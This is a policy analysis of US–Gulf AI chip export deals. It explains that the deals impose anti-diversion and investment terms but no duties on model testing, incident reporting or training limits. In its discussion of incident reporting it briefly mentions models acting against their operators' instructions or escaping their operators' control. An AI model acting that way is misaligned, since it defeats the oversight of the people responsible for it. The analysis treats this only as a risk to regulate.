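# AI safety obligations in bilateral AI chip agreements: why they are missing and what adding them would take

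## What these deals exchange, and what a safety obligation would be

A chips-for-security deal is a bilateral agreement in which the United States permits exports of advanced AI chips and a partner state makes commitments in return on security, export control and often investment. The two most important so far are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. President Trump announced both on a tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The published commitments cover where the chips go and who may use them. They contain little or nothing about the AI models trained on those chips, such as requirements to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or limit the size of training runs. A frontier safety obligation is a binding requirement of this kind, aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable models.

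### Why chips, and why an American license

An AI model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A developer produces them by training, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights. Training one of the most capable ("frontier") models takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more users require more of them. The number of chips a company has therefore limits what it can train in a given time and how many people it can serve.

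In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) offered thresholds for judging the size of a deal, measured in H100s, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. They judged that a first shipment of 18,000 newer Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia would support substantial commercial AI work without threatening the US lead. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers, and over a million at a single company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world. They set these thresholds in May 2025, when developers were planning ever larger clusters, and any gain in training efficiency since then lowers them. They also pointed out that chips alone do not make a frontier developer, since many of the states that want them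 are short of talent.

Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but selling them to Abu Dhabi requires Washington's permission because US export control law applies to certain products even outside the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods that leave the United States, goods shipped onward from one foreign country to another, and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, justified them in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) by saying that foreign adversaries want advanced chips to build AI models that serve their armed forces.

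Where the law requires a license to export chips, the US government can set conditions for granting one, and the deals are negotiations over those conditions. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* traced American leverage in the Middle East to existing restrictions on chip exports there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that chips last three to five years. The leverage therefore continues after the first sale, because buyers need new licenses to replace their chips and the government can refuse them to a buyer that has broken its word.

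### Who gives what to whom

The United States gives access to advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule from July 2026, now says that recipients in the UAE on an approved list may receive them without a license. In return, Washington wants the chips to remain where they were sent, Gulf partners to keep their distance from Chinese hardware and money, and Gulf capital. BIS put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that promises of new investment are often worth less than the headline figures suggest, because they tend to include projects already under way.

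CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argued that the Gulf partnerships might give the United States something more ambitious, a way to shape international AI rules by building governance and technical safeguards into the infrastructure. It also found large gaps in governance and oversight. Just Security had the same doubt in 2025, when it was unclear what rights the US government would keep over how the chips were used.

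BIS writes and enforces the chip rules, though not always on its own initiative. It said its November 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). The State Department has a consulting role. When a company asks to join the UAE list, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Anyone who hopes to add a safety term will have to persuade officials in several parts of the government.

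Gulf governments are both parties to the deals and recipients of the chips. The July rule gives approved status to UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not to state-owned corporations. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group at the center of the UAE's plans, and its cloud business, Core42, have their own entries. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 Humain expanded its arrangement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 for a US customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Qatar may be next, with an allowance of up to 300,000 chips through 2028 according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), though parts of that account remain unconfirmed.

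The deals also involve American companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell computing from their data centers, while OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google develop frontier models. All of these are on the UAE list, along with Apple. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, and the Gulf states rely on it so heavily that Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, treated the recent turmoil at the company as a threat to their plans. The turmoil has also affected the rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

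Three roles recur in these deals. The host government governs the country where the data center is located, the operator runs the data center or sells computing from it, and the developer trains a model and decides on its release. One project can involve companies from several countries. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, brings together G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026.

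### "SI" in federal documents

Recent US rules use "SI" where readers expect "AI" because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. President Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026.

When BIS writes of "super intelligence (SI) chips", it means AI chips. As Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines SI as whatever the US Code already counts as artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, whereas AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect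 beyond any human one.

Agencies have switched terms unevenly. Giella found both on the State Department's page for Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain. Statutes still use the old wording, and Mills (2026) reported in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition. The abbreviation "SI" could also confuse export lawyers, because their field already used it. In the July rule on the UAE, it stands for "significant items", one of the standing reasons for controlling an export. A drafter would do better to define the covered models directly than to rely on either abbreviation.

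### Three aims that share the word "security"

People use the word "security" for different aims, so a deal can have strict security terms that don't affect whether the models are safe.

A common aim in these deals is to keep chips and model weights away from rivals, above all China. The central worry is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a user or country that the export authorization does not cover. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that a good deal would ban resale without US permission, require regular reports on where the chips are, and exclude Chinese owners and equipment from Huawei or ZTE.

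A rival can also rent the chips over a network (remote access), which US controls did not cover for years. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traced the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing capacity was not an export. The November 2026 rule narrowed the gap by requiring exporters to get a license when they know that chips will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

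Model weights have had less protection. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from BIS created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Security can also mean protecting the site from attack by hackers, thieves or saboteurs. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted large data centers to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely. Protecting the site overlaps with keeping weights from rivals, since the same defenses help stop a spy from copying a model off a server, which would defeat both aims.

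The remaining aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from the models themselves. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon, carry out large-scale cyberattacks, or act against its operators' instructions. Physical security and access controls do little here, because the danger comes from authorized users or from the model itself. Federal policy does treat this as a security matter, at least in general terms. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". But BIS included no term on model testing in the UAE rule it issued a month later. Phrases in chip rules that sound like safety terms can also mislead. BIS said in 2024 that it wanted "responsible use" of advanced chips, but the danger it went on to describe was a foreign military obtaining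 them.

### A compliant site and a dangerous model

Suppose an approved operator in Abu Dhabi holds 100,000 advanced chips. It has resold none of them, and its records match those in Washington. Its building contains no Huawei equipment, and the company has no Chinese shareholders. Auditors have approved its cybersecurity. No customer has its headquarters or a parent company in China.

One customer, a start-up from a friendly country, rents half the chips for four months and trains a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. The start-up doesn't know this because nobody required it to check, so it never did. It then posts the weights online, free to download.

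Nobody here has broken an anti-diversion term, because every chip is where it should be. The old control on weights would not have helped even if it had survived, because it covered only models whose developers keep the weights private. The November rule does cover activity inside a data center, but its criteria are where a customer is based and how much computing it gets, and this customer is based in a permitted place. Anyone can now download the model, including the Chinese users all these terms are meant to exclude.

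### Testing, incident reporting and training limits

A testing duty requires a developer to test, before release or at set points during training, whether a model has abilities that could contribute to mass harm, and to report the results to a named authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

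An incident-reporting duty requires a company to notify an authority within a fixed time when a failure of a model or its safeguards causes or nearly causes serious harm. The theft of a model's weights, a model escaping its operator's control, and a user getting real help with a weapon could all count.

A training limit bars a developer from training a model above a stated threshold, or an operator from hosting that training. The ban can be outright or last until a condition is met. The threshold can be an amount of computing or a measured ability of the model.

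In the Abu Dhabi case, these obligations would take effect at different times and fall on different people. A training limit could have stopped the start-up before it began training, and the operator is well placed to apply one because it knows how many chips each customer rents. A test could have caught the problem between training and release, if the test was good and somebody had the power to act on a bad result. An incident report would have come after the weights were online, which was too late for that model, but it might have helped with the next one.

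Some developers already do part of this voluntarily. They publish frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, and that tie release decisions to test results. The start-up may have had such a framework. But a company can rewrite or ignore its own framework, and under a deal with only anti-diversion terms, neither Washington nor Abu Dhabi would have grounds to object.

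## Reading the agreements for what they require

No published text in the Gulf chip deals obliges anyone to test a frontier model, report an AI incident or stop a training run. But the governments have released only two joint statements, several press releases and fact sheets, and one regulation. They have not released the full US-UAE framework, the US-Saudi memorandum on AI or the export licenses, any of which could contain a safety clause.

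A clause's legal force depends on the kind of document it is in. Joint statements and most memorandums of understanding record what two governments intend, and neither government breaks the law by doing otherwise. A regulation binds exporters until the agency changes it. A license condition binds the companies that use the license, and breaching it violates export control law.

### September 2024: safety as a shared intention

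The earliest text is the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a joint statement by the two countries' then national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. It has more about safe AI than any joint text the two governments have published since. The first of its eight areas of cooperation is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the advisers acknowledged that the most advanced technologies need safeguards.

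The statement commits the governments to very little, since its operative words are "we intend to closely collaborate". On safety, they say they intend to foster acceptance of international frameworks, principles and standards, but the statement names none of these and mentions no model, test or threshold. The ethical research it refers to is work on bias and fairness. It mentions incidents once, in a passage on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so it is not a precedent for an AI incident-reporting duty.

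The commercial side is just as general. The advisers gave no chip volume or investment figure and did not mention China or Huawei. They wanted "efficient licensing", closer alignment of regulations to protect national security, and protection for advanced technologies. The details were to follow in a government-to-government memorandum. President Biden left office four months later, and an administration with other priorities produced the next framework.

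### May 2025: the UAE framework

The Commerce Department's official text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) has the same wording and is dated May 16. The governments wrote that the framework rests on "a set of joint commitments" but did not list the commitments or say whether they are legally binding.

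The verb is now "will" instead of "intend to", which sounds firmer. But the United States promised only to facilitate cooperation, including the Abu Dhabi campus, and both governments promised to make Emirati investment in the United States easier. They also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to implement the framework and monitor progress. If both sides wanted a safety term, the working group could take it up without renegotiating the whole framework.

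The framework comes closest to addressing safety in a phrase about meeting US security standards "and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". Infrastructure means buildings, power and chips. A lawyer could argue that the phrase also covers the models running there, but the joint commitments that might settle the point are not public. Twelve days later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington went a little further, writing in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that Stargate UAE would help deliver "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI". This expressed a hope for a commercial project and put no duty on G42, OpenAI or their partners.

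Most of the known terms come from press documents. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to stringent measures against diversion. The two governments also agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity before a sale. The campus's computing is reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. This is the closest thing to a public remote access term in the 2025 documents, and it restricts who may use the computing without specifying what they may do with it.

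The investment terms are more exact. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This supports an earlier pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including those on diversion.

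Neither document has a clause on Chinese equipment, although keeping it out was a stated aim. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. The best-known promise on Huawei came from a company, G42, which agreed to unwind its ties with the Chinese firm as part of its 2024 partnership with Microsoft.

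The chip numbers are unofficial too. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Star added that a fifth would go to G42 and that an earlier American plan had allowed about 100,000 a year in total. If each new chip did the work of two H100s, G42's share alone would within two years reach the 400,000 H100-equivalents that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Some US officials thought Washington had got too little for the increase, and some found the security conditions in the May accord too vague.

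BIS issued the first Nvidia licenses under the accord in the autumn of 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. The licenses were worth several billion dollars, and none of the chips were for G42. The Star reported that further licenses would depend partly on how the investment plans developed. The administration could therefore enforce the investment promise, whatever its legal status, by holding back the next batch of chips, and it could have enforced a safety promise the same way.

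Sacks described checking for diversion as simple because an inspector could visit a data center and "count the racks", since modern server racks are about 2.4 meters tall and very heavy (The National, 2025). Counting racks would show whether hardware had left the building, but not what customers had trained on it.

Congress may know more about these agreements than the public does. In 2022 it extended the Case-Zablocki Act, the law on reporting and publishing international agreements, to cover some non-binding instruments. The State Department's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) implemented the change. If the UAE framework or the Saudi memorandum meets the Act's test, the State Department must send the text to Congress, and staff on the foreign affairs committees would be good people to ask about unpublished clauses.

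### November 2025: Saudi Arabia and the chip approvals

Saudi Arabia got its agreement during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced an AI memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". That phrase could refer to diversion, Chinese hardware, Chinese customers or all three. The crown prince also raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, which covers infrastructure, technology and industry as well as AI.

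The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a joint statement on a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which may be the same instrument as the memorandum. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* quoted the statement almost in full. The statement covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and high-value investment, and it praises the kingdom's land and energy. The ministers wrote of "economic security" and "shared security commitments" but did not mention diversion, export controls or the safe or responsible use of AI, even in the loose terms of the 2024 statement with the UAE.

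The Commerce Department set the firmest terms of that week, attaching duties to export approvals for named companies. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department approved sales to G42 and Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, which are Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance.

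The duties themselves are secret. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions. AGSI, the Arab Gulf States Institute, had similarly complained that October's approvals for US customers in the UAE lacked clear public details. One condition has come to light indirectly, in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which reports that export licenses for the UAE limited China's remote access to data centers there.

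Commerce's wording suggests that the reports concern security. But G42 and Humain had already agreed to report to BIS in return for chips, so adding AI incidents to those reports would have been a smaller request than setting up a new channel. BIS would still have needed staff who could understand them.

The approvals were also small compared with what the two companies wanted. Just Security estimated that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Deliveries were slow too. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

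By then the UAE had made further commitments outside the chip licenses. In January 2026 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain initiative. G42 is also piloting what the UAE Embassy calls a Common Operating Picture, a system to show US partners in real time who is using American chips in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it as "a voluntary framework", so Washington has no publicly known right to insist on it. The embassy describes one set of responsible AI standards as binding, but they are in an assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, not one between states.

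### July 2026: from licenses to a list

BIS put its rule on the UAE into effect on July 10, 2026 and published it four days later. Unlike the 2025 deals, it is available in full. It is also legally binding on those who export and transfer the goods, but it imposes no duty on the UAE as a state.

The rule depends on how the EAR sorts countries into groups. Group A contains favored destinations and Group D contains destinations of concern, with numbered subgroups for different reasons. Until July the UAE was in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology. Its place in D:4 also brought it under the chip controls. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS required licenses for one tier of advanced chips going to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. BIS was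 enforcing its requirement for the most powerful tier for the same set of countries.

BIS first moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which Just Security described as the category of longstanding NATO allies. Exporters shipping to A:5 countries can normally use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets them send many sensitive goods without an individual license if the parties meet certain conditions and keep records. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to approved recipients.

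On its own, the change would have removed the license requirement on advanced chips for almost every buyer in the country. BIS therefore added the UAE back to the chip controls by name, keeping the requirement for the most powerful chips and the servers that contain them, and for a lower tier of advanced chips and servers.

BIS then made an exception for approved entities. An exporter needs no license if the final recipient and every end user are approved for chips on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The list has a section for UAE government agencies, another for G42 and Core42, and a third for eight US companies, including Amazon and xAI, and their subsidiaries. The agencies and the US companies may also use STA for other goods, but G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips and servers. BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed recipient can buy.

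The approvals of G42 and Core42 are temporary. In the Federal Register explanation that precedes the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their status. It did not define a US company, but Just Security cited reports that Emirati officials had promised majority ownership by US investors. Under the regulation itself, the approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means they would expire even if G42 had become a US company by then. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as April 10, but the published rule has April 6 in both the explanation and the regulation.

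Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) confirmed. That includes state-owned corporations without their own entry, private Emirati companies, and foreign cloud providers. BIS said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Any company can ask to join the list, and BIS assesses applicants for STA case by case, based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their record of compliance. The criteria don't mention AI safety, but "national security" is broad enough that BIS could ask about testing under it.

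Part 744 of the EAR still applies to listed recipients. It requires a license for certain uses and users of an item, and approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override that requirement. An exporter who knows of a forbidden use must therefore apply for a license.

The start-up in the earlier example, which rented half of an Abu Dhabi operator's chips, would need a license to import its own chips, and BIS could attach conditions to that license. If it rented chips from Core42 instead, it would never take possession of them. Under BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing, the list probably would not stop the start-up, and there would be no license to attach conditions to.

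The rule's main consequence for AI safety is the loss of those licenses. BIS expected only about 50 fewer license applications a year across all covered goods, but each application gave it a chance to attach conditions. Just Security pointed out that the limits on Chinese remote access were in licenses that no longer apply, and that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return. Whether the old conditions still cover chips already delivered depends on the wording of the licenses, which is not public. The November 2026 rule has since restored some control over large-scale Chinese rental.

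The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments under the May 2025 framework, including matching investment in US data centers. As a reason for trusting the UAE, BIS also cited its commitment to preventing "the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". "Misuse" could in principle include using a model to build a weapon, but the word appears in a press release, and the regulation has no matching duty.

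BIS can still attach conditions to licenses for some buyers. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licenses, and BIS can add a condition to the next one. The same is true of unlisted buyers in the UAE. G42 and Core42 need a decision from BIS by April 2027 to keep receiving chips without a license, and that decision is the next obvious occasion to ask them for safety commitments. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the same treatment as the UAE. If they get it in the same form, BIS will have fewer licenses to attach conditions to.

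### The provisions side by side

In the table, "none" means the published text is complete and has no such term. "None public" means the full text or license is unpublished and might have one.

| Provision | US-UAE statement, September 2024 | US-UAE framework, May 2025 | US-Saudi partnership, November 2025 | G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
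| Legal form | Joint political statement | Government framework, legal status not public | Signed partnership and memorandum, legal status not public | Export approvals with conditions | Federal regulation |
| What is public | Full text | Four-paragraph text and press releases | Joint statement and fact sheet | Short announcement | Full text |
| Chip volume | None | No official figure; press reports of up to 500,000 a year | None public | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents per company | No cap for listed recipients |
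| Diversion | General aim of protecting advanced technology | UAE promises stringent measures | Protection from "foreign influence" | Security requirements, contents unpublished | License needed unless all end users are listed |
| Chinese hardware | None | None public | None public, unless "foreign influence" covers it | None public | None |
| Remote access | None | Customer checks; computing reserved for US hyperscalers and approved providers | None public | Limits on Chinese access to UAE sites, according to Just Security | None |
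| Investment | General support | UAE to match its data centers with equal ones in the US; $1.4 trillion pledge | Wider Saudi pledge of almost $1 trillion | None public | None in the rule; UAE reaffirmed its matching investment |
| Reporting | None | Working group to monitor progress | None public | Required, contents unpublished | Ordinary export records and filings |
| Safe or responsible AI | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" | None public | None public | None |
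| Binding safety duty | None | None public | None public | None public | None |

The more binding the instrument, the weaker its wording on safety. The 2024 statement has the most about safe AI but binds nobody, while the 2026 rule is binding law and has nothing about it. A change of administration explains part of this. The kind of document probably explains some of it too, because diplomats can easily put a general aspiration into a communiqué, whereas an export official needs a term that somebody can apply to a shipment. "Has tested the model for biological weapons capability and sent BIS the results" could be such a term, but "trustworthy" is not.

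The cells for Chinese hardware are blank because no published state-to-state term mentions it. Yet officials spoke openly about keeping Huawei out, and it would be surprising if they had never raised the matter in private. A blank cell therefore doesn't prove that the governments never discussed a subject. A safety clause could also be missing from the public record, but this is less likely, since officials who boasted about excluding China did not claim to have secured anything on model safety.

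### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States has been willing to give AI safety bodies a role in bilateral technology agreements. It signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. All three provide for cooperation between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the partner country's institute. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

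The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the British text, goes furthest. In it, the two governments intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The institutes would work toward best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, exchange staff, and improve "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities". That last aim would cover testing for dangerous capabilities, but neither government promised any particular test, and no developer has to submit a model.

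Japan's version is similar but more commercial. Under the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute would study advanced models and applications in particular sectors "to drive continued AI adoption". The governments wrote of "refocusing" their institutes' partnership. For South Korea, the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) used the same word and described the joint work as "metrology and standards innovation" (metrology is the science of measurement). Its summary does not mention dangerous capabilities.

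None of the three agreements creates a frontier safety obligation. The British and Japanese texts each have a clause ruling out legally binding obligations, and McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that the Korean deal is not binding either. Either side can leave the British or Japanese deal by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two sides cannot agree on a date.

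The British deal also took effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, a condition drafters should avoid copying. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal out of frustration with British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The suspension covered the clause on the two institutes, although nobody had complained about AI testing. A safety term in a Gulf deal would face the same risk if it depended on progress with investment or trade. Japan's deal avoids this problem because it took effect on signature.

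The United States had less to offer in these agreements than in the Gulf deals. Britain, Japan and South Korea were already in the favored country groups, so their companies did not generally need individual US licenses for advanced chips, and the agreements do not allocate chips. The United States was asking for cooperation from governments that had already set up institutes. In the Gulf, it could withhold chips, and it used that leverage to obtain investment and security commitments. The allied agreements contain tested wording for cooperation between institutes, but no example of a government accepting a safety duty in exchange for chips.

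CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommended bringing the individual deals into a common framework with formal oversight. The clause on institutes would fit naturally in that framework, since the United States has already used versions of it with three countries. A Gulf version would first have to name a counterpart for CAISI, which none of the published Gulf texts does. The clause would give Emirati or Saudi officials a way to learn how to evaluate models, and American officials a contact when a test went badly. Requiring the test would still take a separate, binding clause addressed to an operator or developer.

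## Deciding whether a safety condition is warranted

Gulf developers were well behind the frontier in September 2026, so heavy testing requirements for them now would achieve little. It is easier to defend a lighter condition that takes effect only when someone in the Gulf starts a very large training run. BIS's July rule put no limit on how many chips a listed buyer can have, and Washington loses bargaining power as the chips arrive.

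### Why the negotiators left it out

American officials have explained at length what they want from these deals, but in the remarks below they never describe considering and rejecting a safety clause. Their reasons for omitting one therefore have to be inferred from their stated aims.

The main aim was to beat China. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that China would have won the AI race if the whole world were using its technology in five years, and that widespread use of American chips and models would mean an American win (The National, 2026). By that measure, a Gulf data center full of Nvidia chips is a success regardless of what runs on it. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, put the goal more broadly in a remark that CSET quoted, using "stack" to mean the whole set of chips, cloud services and models: "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence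 stack." By March 2026, Sacks was calling the UAE chip sales a turning point in making American technology dominant (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

In *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) contrasted this with the Cold War, when Washington tried to limit how many states had nuclear technology. Washington now wants its AI technology to spread, and any extra condition gets in the way of that. 102.7 WBOW reported that Sacks told an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025 that diffusion "is not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia". That may be a fair answer to worries about diversion, but it doesn't address worries about the models themselves.

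Officials also distrusted safety regulation itself. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CFR set this beside Sacks's line that "we've got to let the private sector cook". The administration was therefore very unlikely to demand safety conditions in Abu Dhabi three months later. This distrust explains the 2025 deals better than the July 2026 rule, which came after Executive Order 14409 had called advanced AI a national security matter. The Commerce Department justified that rule partly by the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Adding new demands would have been awkward because the rule was a reward for an ally.

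Another possible reason is a belief that American companies already take care of safety, though there is less evidence for it. The design of the deals is consistent with this belief. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, all the UAE's chips beyond G42's share were to go to American companies. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of an interview with the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, lists two main tests for cloud companies that want to take part: they must be American and must accept the security protocols. An official could easily assume that a company like Microsoft would apply its safety practices abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also preferred American owners but warned that US companies have limited visibility into how customers use their chips. The start-up in the earlier example could have rented from an American operator with the same result.

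Several outside analysts left safety practice out too. An analysis in Lawfare called for the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI companies and to move government services off Chinese clouds, such as the Tencent service behind the UAE's TAMM platform. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposed adjusting chip exports according to the number of suspected diversions. Neither called for model tests, so this administration's dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain the omission. People who think of chips mainly as goods that could be diverted tend to write terms about diversion rather than safety practice.

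### What Gulf developers have trained

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has the strongest record. Its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) builds the K2 family of models, and MBZUAI publishes enough about some of them for an outsider to estimate how much computing their training used.

The estimate needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The other is the count of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation:

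training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so only their active parameters count.

LLM360's *K2* gives the figures for the first model in the family, and MBZUAI's *K2* gives the token budget for its successor, K2-V2. *K2-V2* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, December 2025) describes that successor. The flagship of the newest generation, K2 Horizon, came out in September 2026. Its launch announcement and model card give no token count, so the table uses 36 trillion, the highest figure for any model in the *ÜberWeb* comparison.

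| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | About 12 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon flagship | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute rose about ninefold from the first model to the second. K2 Horizon has many more parameters in total than K2-V2, but it may have taken no more compute to train because it uses only 23 billion of them at a time. These figures exclude any later reinforcement learning, which can add substantially to the compute used.

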